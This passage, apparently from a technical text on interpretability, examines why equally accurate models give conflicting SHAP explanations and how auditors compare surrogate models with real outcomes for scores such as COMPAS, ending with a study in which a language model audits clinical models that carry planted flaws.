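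Models can also differ only on inputs that the data do not cover. For example, f = x₁ and g = x₂ give the same outputs on data where the two features are always equal. Spieker and colleagues describe a similar case, in which Müller and colleagues (2023) trained models from different starting weights to give exactly the same outputs on a data set. The explanations still disagreed significantly.

To tell which situation applies, the analyst can compare the models' scores on the recorded cases, and then on the mixed inputs that SHAP builds by combining a case with background cases. If the scores differ only on the mixed inputs, the data do not show which model is right there. The size of the gap also limits how far the SHAP values can diverge. If the scores differ by at most δ on every input SHAP uses, the expected outputs also differ by at most δ. Each step of the SHAP formula subtracts one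 expected output from another, so the SHAP values differ by at most 2δ. If δ is one percentage point, a contribution of 10 points in one model is between 8 and 12 in the other. Rankings can change even when δ is small, since contributions as close as 10.1 and 10.0 can swap places.

### What makes the functions differ

When two features carry the same information, the learning algorithm determines how the model divides credit between them. Take a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ whose two features are always equal. Any weights that sum to 1 give the same predictions. Many programs add a ridge penalty, the sum of the squared weights, to the loss. The penalty is ½ for weights of ½ and ½, but 1 for weights of 1 and 0, so training produces equal weights. A decision tree splits on one feature at a time, and once it has split on x₁, x₂ adds no information. The linear model's explanation therefore gives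 both features moderate importance, while the tree's gives all the importance to x₁. If the explanations agree after the analyst adds up the signed SHAP values within each group of correlated features, correlation probably caused the original disagreement.

Some model classes cannot represent certain patterns. Suppose the risk of default is 10 per cent for everyone except applicants with both low income and high debt, for whom it is 50 per cent, and the four groups are again equally large. A small tree can reproduce these risks exactly. The best linear model predicts a risk of 0 per cent for applicants with neither low income nor high debt, 20 per cent for those with one of the two, and 40 per cent for those with both. With a cut-off of 30 per cent, both models refuse the same people, but they explain an applicant with low income and low debt differently.

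| | Tree | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 10% | 20% |
| Average risk | 20% | 20% |
| Credit to low income | +5 | +10 |
| Credit to low debt | −15 | −10 |

In the tree, low debt counts three times as much as low income, because it rules out the dangerous combination. In the linear model, low debt gets the same credit whatever the income. More data would not make the two explanations agree, since the linear model already fits as well as it can. For the refused applicants, income and debt get equal credit in each model, so comparing only refusals would miss the disagreement.

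Curved relationships cause the same problem, even without any interaction. If accident risk is high for the youngest and oldest drivers, a straight line through the data can have a slope near zero. The linear model's explanation then gives age almost no importance, while a tree's ranks it near the top.

The random seed matters only if training uses random numbers and can end at more than one good model. Neural networks usually meet both conditions. Resampling the training data can change any model, but the effect normally shrinks as the sample grows. Suppose income truly contributes 10.2 points on average and debt 10.0, and the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.5. Debt will rank first in about 34 per cent of retrainings. With 100 times as many cases, the standard error falls to 0.05 and debt will almost never rank first. Apicella and colleagues cite an experiment by Poiret and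 colleagues (2023) in which explanations became more stable as the training data grew.

| Cause | Does more data of the same kind help? | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated features | Only if the features sometimes differ | Compare the totals for each correlated group |
| A pattern that one class cannot represent | No | Add the interaction or curve to the simpler model and compare again |
| Random seed | Not necessarily | Retrain on the same data with new seeds |
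| Resampled data | Usually | Retrain on resamples with the seed fixed |

### A comparison across 24 data sets

Thackshanaramana measured how often common types of model have different explanations for cases they classify the same way. The 24 data sets come from fields including medicine, lending and physics, and each has 208 to 45,211 cases and 4 to 856 features. Thackshanaramana trained four tree models (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and a random forest) and a logistic regression on each one with default settings, using three seeds, which gave 360 models. For test cases that all five models labelled the same way, Thackshanaramana then calculated the rank correlation ρ between the SHAP explanations for each of the ten pairs of models.

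In 35.4 per cent of the 93,510 comparisons, ρ was below 0.5, the paper's threshold for substantial disagreement, and in 18.0 per cent it was below 0.3. The mean ρ was 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and the logistic regression. This difference was statistically significant in 23 of the 24 data sets. It persisted with other linear models, which agreed with one another at 0.76 to 0.83 and with the trees at 0.39 to 0.47. Among the tree models, the three boosted models agreed best, at 0.71 to 0.73, while the random forest agreed with them at 0.59 to 0.61.

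The models often disagreed about the top features, which are the ones people look at. Across 20 of the data sets, 76.8 per cent of pairs differed on at least one of the top three features, and 8.0 per cent had none in common. The most striking case was American census data, where the models predict whether a person has a high income. Among 200 people whom XGBoost and the logistic regression classified the same way, the top-three lists differed for 99.5 per cent. XGBoost's lists usually contained marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression's contained education, sex and age. An auditor would ask about sex discrimination after seeing only the logistic regression's explanation, but might not after seeing only XGBoost's. However, the relationship feature includes the categories "husband" and "wife", which reveal a person's sex, so correlated features could account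 for much of this disagreement.

Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to model class and offers a theorem in support. According to the theorem, if the true pattern contains an interaction, models of the same class will agree with each other more than trees agree with linear models, however much data there is. The lending example above shows that this mechanism is real. The theorem also predicts that the gap disappears when there are no interactions, but the example of young and old drivers contradicts that. Its proof also assumes that nearly equal SHAP values must have nearly equal rankings, which is false whenever two features are almost tied.

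### How far the result holds

The paper calls the models "prediction-equivalent", which it formally defines as giving the same label to every case in the data. The models in the experiment met this definition only because the analysis excluded the cases on which they disagreed, about a third of the test set. Even on the remaining cases, the models may have given very different scores. A model that gives a 51 per cent risk of default and one that gives 99 per cent both predict default, but they are different functions.

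The logistic regression was also less accurate, averaging 0.792 compared with 0.827 for XGBoost. Its error rate was 20.8 per cent, about a fifth higher than XGBoost's 17.3 per cent. It would still be in the Rashomon set if the margin were five percentage points, but not if the margin were 5 per cent of XGBoost's error rate, which would exclude models with error rates above 18.2 per cent. Part of the gap between trees and linear models may therefore come from comparing more accurate models with less accurate ones. Averages over all 24 data sets cannot show how large that part is, because the logistic regression may be as accurate as the trees on some data sets and much less accurate on others.

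Thackshanaramana fixed the split between training and test cases on 20 data sets to rule out chance differences in training. Pairs of XGBoost models with different seeds agreed with a mean ρ of 1.000 and no variation. XGBoost and logistic regression agreed at 0.369, and 61.9 per cent of their comparisons fell below the threshold. The paper treats this as its central result and concludes that variation in training explains none of the gap.

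But according to its documentation, XGBoost by default builds trees using all the cases and features rather than a random subset. The models with different seeds were therefore probably identical, which would make a perfect score inevitable. Training each model on a fresh resample would have been a better control.

Thackshanaramana also used different explanation methods, TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, and the paper does not state which output scale either method explained. If KernelSHAP explained probabilities, its scale matched the one TreeSHAP usually uses for forests, and agreement between the forest and the logistic regression was 0.398. If it explained log-odds, its scale matched the one TreeSHAP usually uses for boosted models, and agreement between those models and the logistic regression was 0.41 to 0.43. Agreement was about 0.4 in both cases,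 so mismatched scales are unlikely to be the main reason for the gap.

It is harder to rule out that the SHAP methods treated unknown features differently. TreeSHAP can work without background data by using the number of training cases in each branch, whereas KernelSHAP needs background cases. If the study used TreeSHAP this way, every comparison between a tree and the logistic regression also compared two ways of filling in unknown features. This may be another reason, besides LIME's linear approximation, why the gap was so much smaller with LIME, which applies the same procedure to every model.

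KernelSHAP's sampling noise could add to the gap on data sets with many features. An appendix reports a variance of 0.007 between repeated KernelSHAP runs, about a twentieth of the variance between models, which is probably where the ratio of 21.6 mentioned earlier comes from. This suggests the noise is small, but the appendix gives only one figure, and KernelSHAP had only 1,000 samples to estimate the contributions of up to 856 features. Agreement between trees and the logistic regression was lowest, at 0.287, on data sets with more than 50 features. Thackshanaramana takes this as a sign of more interactions, but noise and the shuffling of near-zero features at the bottom of the ranking would also lower agreement.

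A further experiment added neural networks.

| Pair | Mean ρ | Comparisons below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Two neural networks agreed with each other only slightly more than a linear model agreed with a tree. Being in the same class therefore did little to make their explanations consistent, and Thackshanaramana acknowledges that this complicates the argument. The study gives good evidence that tree models usually agree more with one another than with linear models, but it does not isolate model class as the cause. That would require models with matching accuracy on each data set, all explained by the same method with the same background cases and output scale.

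### A reliability score for single cases

An average over many data sets cannot tell a bank whether the explanation it is about to send to one applicant is stable. For this purpose, Thackshanaramana proposes a reliability score, the mean rank correlation over all pairs of k models that give the case x the same label:

R(x) = 2/(k(k − 1)) × Σ_{i<j} ρ(φ_i(x), φ_j(x))

Here φ_i(x) is the list of SHAP values from model i. If three models have pairwise correlations of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, R is 0.6. The paper suggests reporting an explanation when R is above 0.7 and treating it as tentative when R is between 0.5 and 0.7. When R is below 0.5, it suggests not presenting any single explanation as definitive. The paper gives an R of 0.38 for the COMPAS defendant in the previous section. Using the recalculated correlation between XGBoost and logistic regression would raise R only to about 0.42.

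To validate the score, Thackshanaramana calculated it from four models and checked whether the fifth agreed. The fifth model agreed 89.2 per cent of the time when R was above 0.7, and 34.1 per cent of the time when it was below 0.5. The score is informative, but Thackshanaramana acknowledges choosing the thresholds using the same data, and does not define exactly what counts as agreement with the fifth model. Four of the five models were also trees, so most of these checks compared a tree with a group of mostly other trees.

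The score depends heavily on which models the analyst includes. With the average correlations from the main experiment, all five models give a mean of 0.57, which counts as tentative. Leaving out the random forest and the logistic regression raises the mean to 0.72, high enough to report the explanation with confidence, even though the applicant and the deployed model are the same. A bank that uses R would need to fix the list of models in advance and publish it with the score.

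### Whether uncertain predictions give a warning

Many organisations already monitor where predictions are uncertain, but this may not reveal where explanations are unstable. Brunet and colleagues studied the link between explanations and uncertainty. According to Ley and colleagues' summary of the findings, neither disagreement between models' predictions nor epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty due to limited knowledge, which more data could reduce) reliably indicates explanation multiplicity. Thackshanaramana suggests that disagreement between explanations is concentrated near the decision boundary, but does not report a measurement of it.

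The models f and g make identical predictions on all recorded cases, yet their explanations are completely different. The reverse can also happen. If two linear models have the same coefficients but one always predicts a risk 10 points higher, their predictions differ for every applicant and may lead to different decisions. Their SHAP values are still identical, because a constant added to every output cancels out. An organisation that checks explanations only for borderline applicants could miss conflicting explanations for applicants whose predictions look secure.

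*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) draws on the same finding to argue for fixing part of the explanation before training. In its design, every training run uses the same library of concepts, the same baseline and the same additive form, so explanations from different runs are directly comparable. They can still divide credit among the concepts differently, because the runs end with different parameters.

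### Networks that differ only in training

In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed retrained image networks with new seeds, a different order of training images or a different dropout rate. Some networks recognised handwritten digits, and others checked a collection of 77,483 chest X-rays for oedema, a build-up of fluid.

To compare two networks, they trained a simple classifier to tell which network a SHAP explanation came from. If M is the classifier's accuracy, they define

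separability = 2 × |M − 0.5|

and consistency as 1 minus the average separability over all pairs. If the classifier can only guess, M is 0.5 and consistency is 1. If it always identifies the network, consistency is 0. The X-ray networks had a consistency of 0.33, which corresponds to an M of about 0.83. For the digit networks, consistency ranged from 0 to 0.22, although most of them classified over 98 per cent of digits correctly. A support vector machine, a type of model that separates classes with a boundary as far as possible from both, scored 0.94 on the digits.

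The abstract contrasts 33 per cent with 94 per cent, but these figures come from different tasks, and the support vector machine was never tested on X-rays. Its high score is unsurprising because its training problem, like that of logistic regression, has a single best solution.

Consistency can be misleadingly low or high. If one network always gives a corner pixel slightly more credit than the other does, a classifier can tell their explanations apart every time, so consistency is 0 even if the explanations match in every important respect. In the earlier example of two models that swap the credit between two applicants, both models produce the same collection of explanations, so the classifier can only guess and consistency is 1, even though the models explain each applicant differently. Low consistency therefore shows that retraining changed the explanations systematically, but an analyst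 still has to compare them case by case to see whether the change matters.

Watson and colleagues looked at individual X-rays and found that some differences between the models' explanations were in the lungs and heart, where a doctor would look, and others were in the background. The digit networks had similar final layers, but their middle layers differed considerably. This fits the idea that networks can reach the same answers in different ways.

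Apicella and colleagues found that, on tabular data, new starting weights generally change the top features more than a new data order or dropout pattern does. This held for all four attribution methods they tried. On photographs, the effects of these sources of randomness differed much less, and widening the accuracy margin barely changed the overlap in top features.

The contrast between tables and photographs is hard to interpret because Apicella and colleagues used a plain network for the tables and a convolutional one, designed for images, for the photographs. The overlap expected by chance is k/n on average, which is 10 per cent here however many features there are. This doesn't support their suggestion that agreement by chance is more likely for images, where the top 10 per cent can include about 307 values.

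### What agreement among many models proves

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-model consensus of explanations and beyond for image classification models*, looked for features that most image models share. They formed a committee of 81 networks for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and another of 85 for photographs of birds. For each photograph, they explained every network's prediction, put the explanations on a common scale and averaged them into a consensus. They then scored each network by how similar its explanations were to the consensus. They did this with both LIME, which scores regions of the image, and SmoothGrad, which scores pixels by averaging gradients over slightly noisy copies of the image.

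In the bird photographs, the consensus matched the recorded outline of the bird better than any single network's explanations did. Networks closer to the consensus also tended to be more accurate, with correlations of about 0.8 on ImageNet and 0.9 on the birds. Around 15 randomly chosen networks were enough for a consensus nearly as good as the full committee's.

The correlation with accuracy did not hold among 16 similar networks, the ResNets. The committees included both old, weak networks and recent, strong ones, and much of the correlation may come from the difference between the two groups. Someone choosing between equally accurate models therefore has little reason to prefer the one nearest the consensus.

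Li and colleagues believe that the consensus explains the data rather than any individual model. Their argument is that averaging removes the influence of the particular model, which they write as

p(f) = ∫ p(f | M) p(M) dM

where p(f | M) is the importance of the features f according to model M, and p(M) is the weight given to each model. In practice, the committee determines p(M). All the bird networks had first learned from ImageNet and then trained on the same bird photographs. Averaging cancels the quirks of individual networks, but it preserves anything that all of them learned, including a shared mistake.

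The match with the birds' outlines is better evidence than the agreement within the committee, because the outlines do not come from the committee. The match makes it unlikely that the networks rely mainly on the background, such as water behind a duck, but it would not reveal a misleading feature on the bird itself. The photographs also each had one main object, and in an example with several objects the consensus only partly matched the outlines.

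### Shared shortcuts and underspecification

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the outcome in the available data but stops working elsewhere, such as the scanner's mark that ten networks might all rely on. Watson and colleagues describe a real case in which networks for diagnosing pneumonia learned to detect a metal token radiologists had placed in the picture. The token showed which hospital an X-ray came from, and some hospitals had more pneumonia than others. The model ranked a patient with pneumonia above one without it 77 per cent of the time, but it failed to generalise to other hospitals.

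D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return distinct models that perform equally well on the test data. Ley and colleagues report that D'Amour and colleagues found this to be a key reason for poor behaviour after deployment, and distinguished it from failures caused by a mismatch between the training data and the place of use. When training is underspecified, one model may work at a new hospital while another of equal test accuracy fails, whereas models that share a shortcut all fail together.

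Ordinary test data cannot distinguish these problems, because the shortcut still predicts the outcome in them. The analyst needs shifted data in which it no longer does. For the X-rays, the analyst can take diagnosed images that none of the networks trained on, randomly swap the tokens between them, leave the lungs untouched, and then measure each network's accuracy on the altered images.

Suppose half the patients are ill, and a network could classify 80 per cent of patients correctly on ordinary test data using either the token or the lungs.

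| What ten networks rely on | Accuracy on ordinary test data | Accuracy after swapping tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All use the token | 80% for each | 50% for each |
| Five use the token, five the lungs | 80% for each | 50% for five, 80% for five |
| All use the lungs | 80% for each | 80% for each |

The explanations would agree both when all ten networks use the token and when all ten use the lungs, but only the networks that use the token lose accuracy after the swap. If accuracy then varies widely between networks, training was underspecified with respect to the token. The average alone could hide this, since five networks at 50 per cent and five at 80 per cent have the same average as ten networks at 65 per cent that each rely partly on the token.

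X-rays from a new hospital are a useful second test because they can expose shortcuts that nobody suspected. But the new hospital will also have different machines and patients, so a drop in every network's accuracy does not identify the cause. If the networks stay accurate after the token swap but all fail at the new hospital, the analyst should look for another feature they all rely on, and can repeat the swap with each candidate.

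## Finding hidden bias by comparing a surrogate with real outcomes

To tell whether a score treats people worse than the facts justify, an auditor needs to compare it with real outcomes, not only with other models. For example, a surrogate may show that a bank's score adds risk for applicants under 25, but those applicants may really default more often, so the auditor needs to know how much extra risk the actual defaults justify.

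*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) audits a black box by training two readable models of the same form on the same cases. The mimic model predicts the black box's scores, and the outcome model predicts what really happened. If the mimic model adds more risk for a feature than the outcome model does, the black box may be overstating that feature's effect. The method needs only past cases with their features, scores and outcomes, so it works even if the auditor can't query the black box.

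### Carrying out the comparison

Once the auditor has the file, they check how the score relates to real risk. In the Chicago police data described below, real risk hardly changed with the score until about 350, then rose steeply. In a mimic model of the raw scores, a feature that moved people from 100 to 300 would look important, although it made almost no difference to their risk. Tan and colleagues therefore calibrate such scores by fitting a curve that never falls and using it to convert each score to a scale that is linear in the log-odds of the outcome. If the score's relationship with the log-odds is already linear, the auditor only has to convert the units.

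Calibrating the scores to real outcomes removes any tendency to overstate everyone's risk, so the comparison can then detect only errors that vary with a feature. The auditor must fit a single calibration curve for everyone, because separate curves for men and women would make each group's average calibrated score match its outcomes, which could erase the difference the auditor wants to find.

The auditor then fits the two models. The mimic model minimises the average squared error

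(1/T) Σ (S(x) − Ŝ(x))²

where T is the number of cases, S(x) is the calibrated score of case x, and Ŝ(x) is the mimic model's prediction. The outcome model minimises the usual loss for yes-or-no outcomes,

−(1/T) Σ [O(x) log p(x) + (1 − O(x)) log(1 − p(x))]

where O(x) is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it did not, and p(x) is the predicted probability. Both are additive models with one curve per feature and, if needed, terms for pairs of features. This form matters because the auditor can subtract one curve from another, whereas there is no obvious way to subtract two decision trees.

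For each value of a feature, the difference is

d = s(x) − o(x)

where s is the mimic model's curve for the feature and o is the outcome model's. A positive d means that the score adds more risk than the outcomes support. Both curves should average zero over the same cases, or a constant could move between the curve and the model's starting value and create a false difference.

To find out whether a difference could be noise, Tan and colleagues refit both models many times. They set aside 15 per cent of the cases for testing and repeatedly divide the others into training and validation cases, then start again with a different test set. If there are K test sets, s̄ₖ is the curve's average value over all the fits that share test set k, and s̄ is its average over all fits, the variance is

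Var(s) = (1/K) Σₖ (s̄ₖ − s̄)²

and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is

d ± 1.96 √(Var(s) + Var(o) − 2Cov(s, o))

The interval accounts for covariance because both models train on the same cases, so an unusual sample tends to move both curves together. Suppose that for applicants under 25 the mimic model adds 0.50 to the log-odds of default and the outcome model adds 0.20. If the variances are 0.0064 and 0.0100 and the covariance is 0.0040, the interval is 0.30 ± 0.18, or 0.12 to 0.48. This excludes zero, so the difference is probably not noise. An extra 0.30 gives a young applicant with a true risk of 20 per cent a score that corresponds to a risk of about 25 per cent.

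Tan and colleagues describe their variance estimate as conservative, meaning it tends to make the intervals too wide. But each interval covers only one point on a curve. An auditor who checks 40 points with no real differences should still expect about two intervals to exclude zero.

### Why race and sex stay in the models

Many scores may not use race or sex, but Tan and colleagues deliberately include them in both models. A score can disadvantage a racial group without using race, as in the earlier postcode example. If the auditor leaves race out, the mimic model spreads this disadvantage over the curves for income, education and other features related to race, where it is hard to recognise. Including race lets one curve show whatever the other features do not account for.

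According to Tan and colleagues, a flat race curve in the mimic model indicates that the black box neither uses race nor shows racial bias. That conclusion isn't justified when the data contain a close stand-in for race, such as that postcode. If the score penalises the postcode, the fitting procedure can attribute the whole effect to the postcode and leave the race curve flat. To check for this, the auditor can refit both models without the postcode and compare their race curves.

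### Two scores with known ingredients

Tan and colleagues first tried the method on two scores whose inputs were public. One was a score that Goel and colleagues had proposed for stop-and-frisk searches by New York police, to predict whether a stopped person has a weapon. It gives 3 points if the main reason for the stop is a suspicious object, 1 point if the sight or sound of criminal activity is a further reason, and 1 point for a bulge in the person's clothing. Tan and colleagues used it to score 126,457 stops from 2012 and gave the mimic model 40 features. The mimic model recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and gave the other features a weight of zero. This was an easy test because the score is itself additive and the data included every feature it uses.

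The other was a Chicago police score for the risk that someone will be involved in a shooting, as a victim or an offender. The published data have 16 features, and the police say the score uses eight of them. The mimic model gave importance to those eight and none to the rest, which include race and sex. The outcome model found some predictive information in the unused features, so the mimic model's curves for them were not flat simply because the features were useless. The mimic model's typical error was about 17 points on a scale from 0 to 500, compared with 14 for a random forest, so its additive form missed some of the score's structure, but the model still identified the score's inputs.

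In both tests, the file contained every feature that the score used. Auditors of a secret score usually don't know whether theirs does.

### The COMPAS audit

In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against African Americans. ProPublica had obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County through a public records request, matched them with later arrests, and published the data. Tan and colleagues used these data to compare COMPAS scores with the outcomes.

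| Feature | What the comparison showed |
|---|---|
| Number of prior offences | The two curves largely agreed |
| Age 20 to 70 | The two curves were very similar |
| Age 18 and 19 | The mimic model gave low risk, but the outcome model gave its highest |
| Age over 70 | The curves differed by more than their intervals allowed |
| Race | COMPAS gave African Americans more risk, and white defendants less, than the outcomes supported |
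| Sex | COMPAS gave women more risk, and men less, than the outcomes supported |

Tan and colleagues argue that the agreement on prior offences makes the other differences more credible, because it suggests that the mimic model represents COMPAS well. But the mimic model reproduced COMPAS scores poorly. On the scale from 1 to 10, the root-mean-square error was 2.11 points for a linear mimic model, 2.01 for the additive one, 2.00 for the additive one with terms for pairs of features, and 2.02 for a random forest. If all ten scores were equally common, their variance would be 8.25, and an error of 2.01 would correspond to an R² of 0.51, leaving about half of the variation in COMPAS scores unexplained.

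More flexible models did not help, and more data barely helped. When Tan and colleagues added about 3,000 people with scores but no recorded outcomes to the mimic model's training data, its error fell only from 2.0 to 1.98. Training on just 1,000 people raised the error only to 2.1. The remaining explanation is that COMPAS uses information missing from the file.

### Testing for missing features

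Tan and colleagues propose a test for important features missing from the file. Suppose unemployment raises both the COMPAS score and the real risk of reoffending, but the file doesn't record it. The mimic model's predicted scores and the outcome model's predicted risks will then both tend to be too low for unemployed defendants and too high for employed ones, so the two models' errors will be positively correlated. If the file contained every important feature, the errors would not be correlated in this way.

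For COMPAS, the 95 per cent interval for the Pearson correlation was 0.10 to 0.13, and two rank correlations gave similar results. For the stop-and-frisk score and for Lending Club, an online lender, the correlations were indistinguishable from zero. The Chicago intervals either included zero or began at 0.01.

A correlation of 0.10 looks small, but yes-or-no outcomes are so noisy that even an important missing feature may not produce a much larger one. Suppose half of defendants have an unrecorded feature that raises their score by 4 points and their chance of reoffending from 40 to 50 per cent. The mimic model predicts the middle, so it is off by 2 points for everyone, about the same error as in the COMPAS audit. The outcome model predicts 45 per cent for everyone. The correlation between the signed errors is (2 × 0.05)/(2 × 0.497), or 0.10. (The paper's notation leaves it unclear whether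 the test keeps the signs of the errors, so this is only a rough guide to the published figures.)

The test cannot detect every missing feature. If COMPAS used an unrecorded feature that had no relation to reoffending, its absence would increase only the mimic model's errors, so the two models' errors would not be correlated. Such a feature could do the most harm, because it would raise some people's scores for no good reason. The test can also give a false alarm. If both additive models miss the same interaction between recorded features, their errors may be correlated even when no feature is missing.

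A missing feature can create a difference between the two models' race curves even if the score does not use race. Suppose the score adds 3 points for unemployment, which affects 60 per cent of one racial group and 30 per cent of the other. If the data leave out employment, the mimic model adds 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 more points for the group with higher unemployment. The gap in the outcome model may differ because it depends on how strongly unemployment predicts reoffending. For simplicity, the table puts both models on the same points scale.

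| Points that the outcomes support for unemployment | Race gap in the mimic model | Race gap in the outcome model | Difference | Correlated errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | No |

The comparison therefore gives some protection against missing features. If the score gives an unrecorded feature the right weight, the feature affects both race curves equally and its effect cancels out. The curves differ if the score gives the feature too much weight. An auditor could then correctly conclude that the score overstates the risk of one racial group, even though the formula does not use race.

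Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) reject this type of analysis for COMPAS as "not valid" in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, because so many of the inputs are unmeasured. By their count, the public records supply only four of the 26 questionnaire items used in the general COMPAS score, and none of the 12 on work and education or the 10 on drug use. Their objection rules out reading the curves as the COMPAS formula, but it does not refute the narrower finding that, among defendants with the same recorded features, the scores differed by race more than the recorded outcomes did. That finding depends on the quality of the outcome data.

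### Other explanations for a difference

Tan and colleagues treat each difference as something to investigate, and they offer several possible explanations for the differences in COMPAS, including missing features. The table lists three others, along with one from the Lending Club audit and one that concerns the outcomes.

| Possible cause | Where it may apply | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
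| Too few cases | Only 3 per cent of defendants were aged 18 to 20, 0.5 per cent were over 70 and 19 per cent were women | Whether the difference persists with more cases from these groups |
| The score cannot represent an interaction | Very young age interacted strongly with sex, the severity of the charge and the length of stay | Whether the difference remains after adding these pairs to both models |
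| The score is deliberately simple | COMPAS may use a simple rule for extreme ages | Whether the mimic model's curve is smooth where the outcomes are noisy |
| The score is missing recent events | Lending Club's score during the American housing crisis | Whether the difference changes from year to year |
| The outcomes are biased or wrong | Arrests as a measure of reoffending | Whether another measure, such as convictions, gives the same result |

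The Lending Club audit covered loans from 2007 to 2011 that had already matured. In the outcome model, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008 than in later years. This effect was much weaker in the mimic model. Tan and colleagues suggest that the lender was slow to update its score. Hindsight may also explain the difference, since the outcome model learned from defaults that happened after the lender had scored the loans. The records cover only loans that Lending Club financed, so they can't show how rejected applicants would have behaved.

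Biased outcomes are more serious because they can hide a bias or create a false one. Suppose 50 per cent of people in each of two groups reoffend, but police rearrest 80 per cent of reoffenders in group A and 60 per cent in group B. The recorded reoffending rates are then 40 and 30 per cent, a gap of 0.44 in log-odds.

| Score | Gap in the mimic model (A minus B) | Gap in the outcome model | What the audit suggests |
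|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the recorded arrests | 0.44 | 0.44 | No bias |
| Predicts true reoffending | 0 | 0.44 | Bias in favour of group A |

The auditor would find no bias in a score that repeats the police's bias, and would suspect a score that avoids it. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that historical discrimination may have affected the COMPAS outcomes. If police were more likely to arrest African Americans who reoffended than other people who reoffended, the outcome model overstated African Americans' risk, and COMPAS overstated it by even more than the audit found.

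The outcomes may also contain mistakes. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found one in the file ProPublica prepared for studying reoffending within two years. ProPublica correctly left out people who had not reoffended but had been observed for less than two years, but it wrongly kept people observed for less than two years who had reoffended. This added 998 people to the 2,473 reoffenders who belonged in the file, and raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The file leaves out about 3,100 people with scores, close to the 3,000 without outcomes in Tan and colleagues' audit, so they probably used it.

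The mistake probably distorted the audit less than it distorted the reoffending rate. If ProPublica had added reoffenders at random, the log-odds of reoffending would have risen by 0.37 for everyone, which would have changed the outcome model's starting value but not its curves. But the extra reoffenders had all entered the data late and reoffended fairly quickly, so the curves for features linked to quick reoffending could have shifted. In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues warn more generally against using COMPAS data to test algorithms without considering how complex criminal justice data are.

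### Reconstructing COMPAS one part at a time

Rudin and colleagues tried to avoid the problem of missing inputs by isolating the effect of age. They assumed that COMPAS adds up separate terms, that a criminal record and questionnaire answers never lower the total, and that at most ages the data include someone for whom these terms add nothing. If so, the lowest score at each age shows the age term alone. They worked with the raw score, which the company converts to the scale from 1 to 10. In the general score, the age term fell by 0.056 a year up to the age of 33, by 0.033 a year from 33 to about 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. However, the company's guide for practitioners gives a formula in which age has a linear effect.

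The reconstruction also conflicts with the mimic model. The reconstruction's age term is highest at 18, whereas the mimic model gave 18- and 19-year-olds low risk. If the reconstruction is right, something other than age must have caused those low scores, perhaps answers to the missing questions. Rudin and colleagues had predicted that when age is correlated with unrecorded inputs, a surrogate would wrongly attribute their effects to age.

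Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age term from each COMPAS score and tried to predict the remainder with and without race. For boosted trees, the typical error was 0.521 without race and 0.506 with it, and adding race also improved the three other methods only slightly. They therefore suggest that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known.

But a small gain in accuracy can come with a noticeable gap between groups. Suppose there are two racial groups of equal size, and race is independent of the other features. If the groups' scores differ by g, a model that ignores race is off by g/2 for everyone, which adds g²/4 to the average squared error. The fall in error from 0.521 to 0.506 then corresponds to a g of about 0.25, as large as the effect of being four years younger in one's twenties. The missing questions could account for this gap, so it doesn't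 prove that COMPAS uses race. But because the gap can be this large when the gain in accuracy is small, an auditor should estimate both.

Equivant (formerly Northpointe), the company that makes COMPAS, disputed parts of the analysis. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), a rejoinder by Rudin and colleagues, quotes the company's reply that the formula in the guide was only an informal description. The company also explained that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. After they switched to arrests, the link between COMPAS and criminal history became somewhat clearer. Researchers often write that COMPAS uses 137 inputs, but according to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of those questionnaire items are not used in the risk score. Outsiders could not have settled any of these points from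 the scores alone.

Rudin and colleagues also question part of ProPublica's evidence of bias, that COMPAS wrongly labelled more African Americans than white people as high risk. Their preprint, *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018), tests a rule that predicts rearrest for everyone aged 24 or under and for nobody else. The rule's false alarm rate was about 10 percentage points higher for African Americans (median age 27 in the data) than for white defendants (median age 33). Despite this gap, the race curve in Distill-and-Compare would be flat for this rule, because the method compares people of the same age. An auditor therefore has to report both the race curve and the error rates.

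### A test with planted flaws

Nobody outside the company knows the COMPAS formula, so outsiders can't check how many of its faults these audits found or missed. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, instead planted faults in medical models and tested whether an auditor could find them. They used data on 19,435 patients from the International Stroke Trial and trained their models on the earlier patients, using 25 features recorded when each patient joined. They trained four types of model for each of two outcomes within six months (death, and death or dependency), which gave eight clean models. They then made three copies of each and planted one fault in each copy.

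| Planted flaw | What it did | Runs that found it |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimated subgroup | Lowered the log-odds by 1 for a group of 6 to 13 per cent of patients, which turns a risk of 50 per cent into 27 | 24 of 24 |
| Reversed risk factor | Made a factor known to raise risk lower it instead | 21 of 24 |
| Implausible step | Made the log-odds jump by 1 at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or time since the stroke | 24 of 24 |

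The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It examined each of the 32 models three times and could only run calculations and request predictions. Its instructions were to look for these three kinds of problems and write a surrogate, but they did not mention that anyone had planted flaws. Liu and Yang fixed the rules for judging its answers before the first run.

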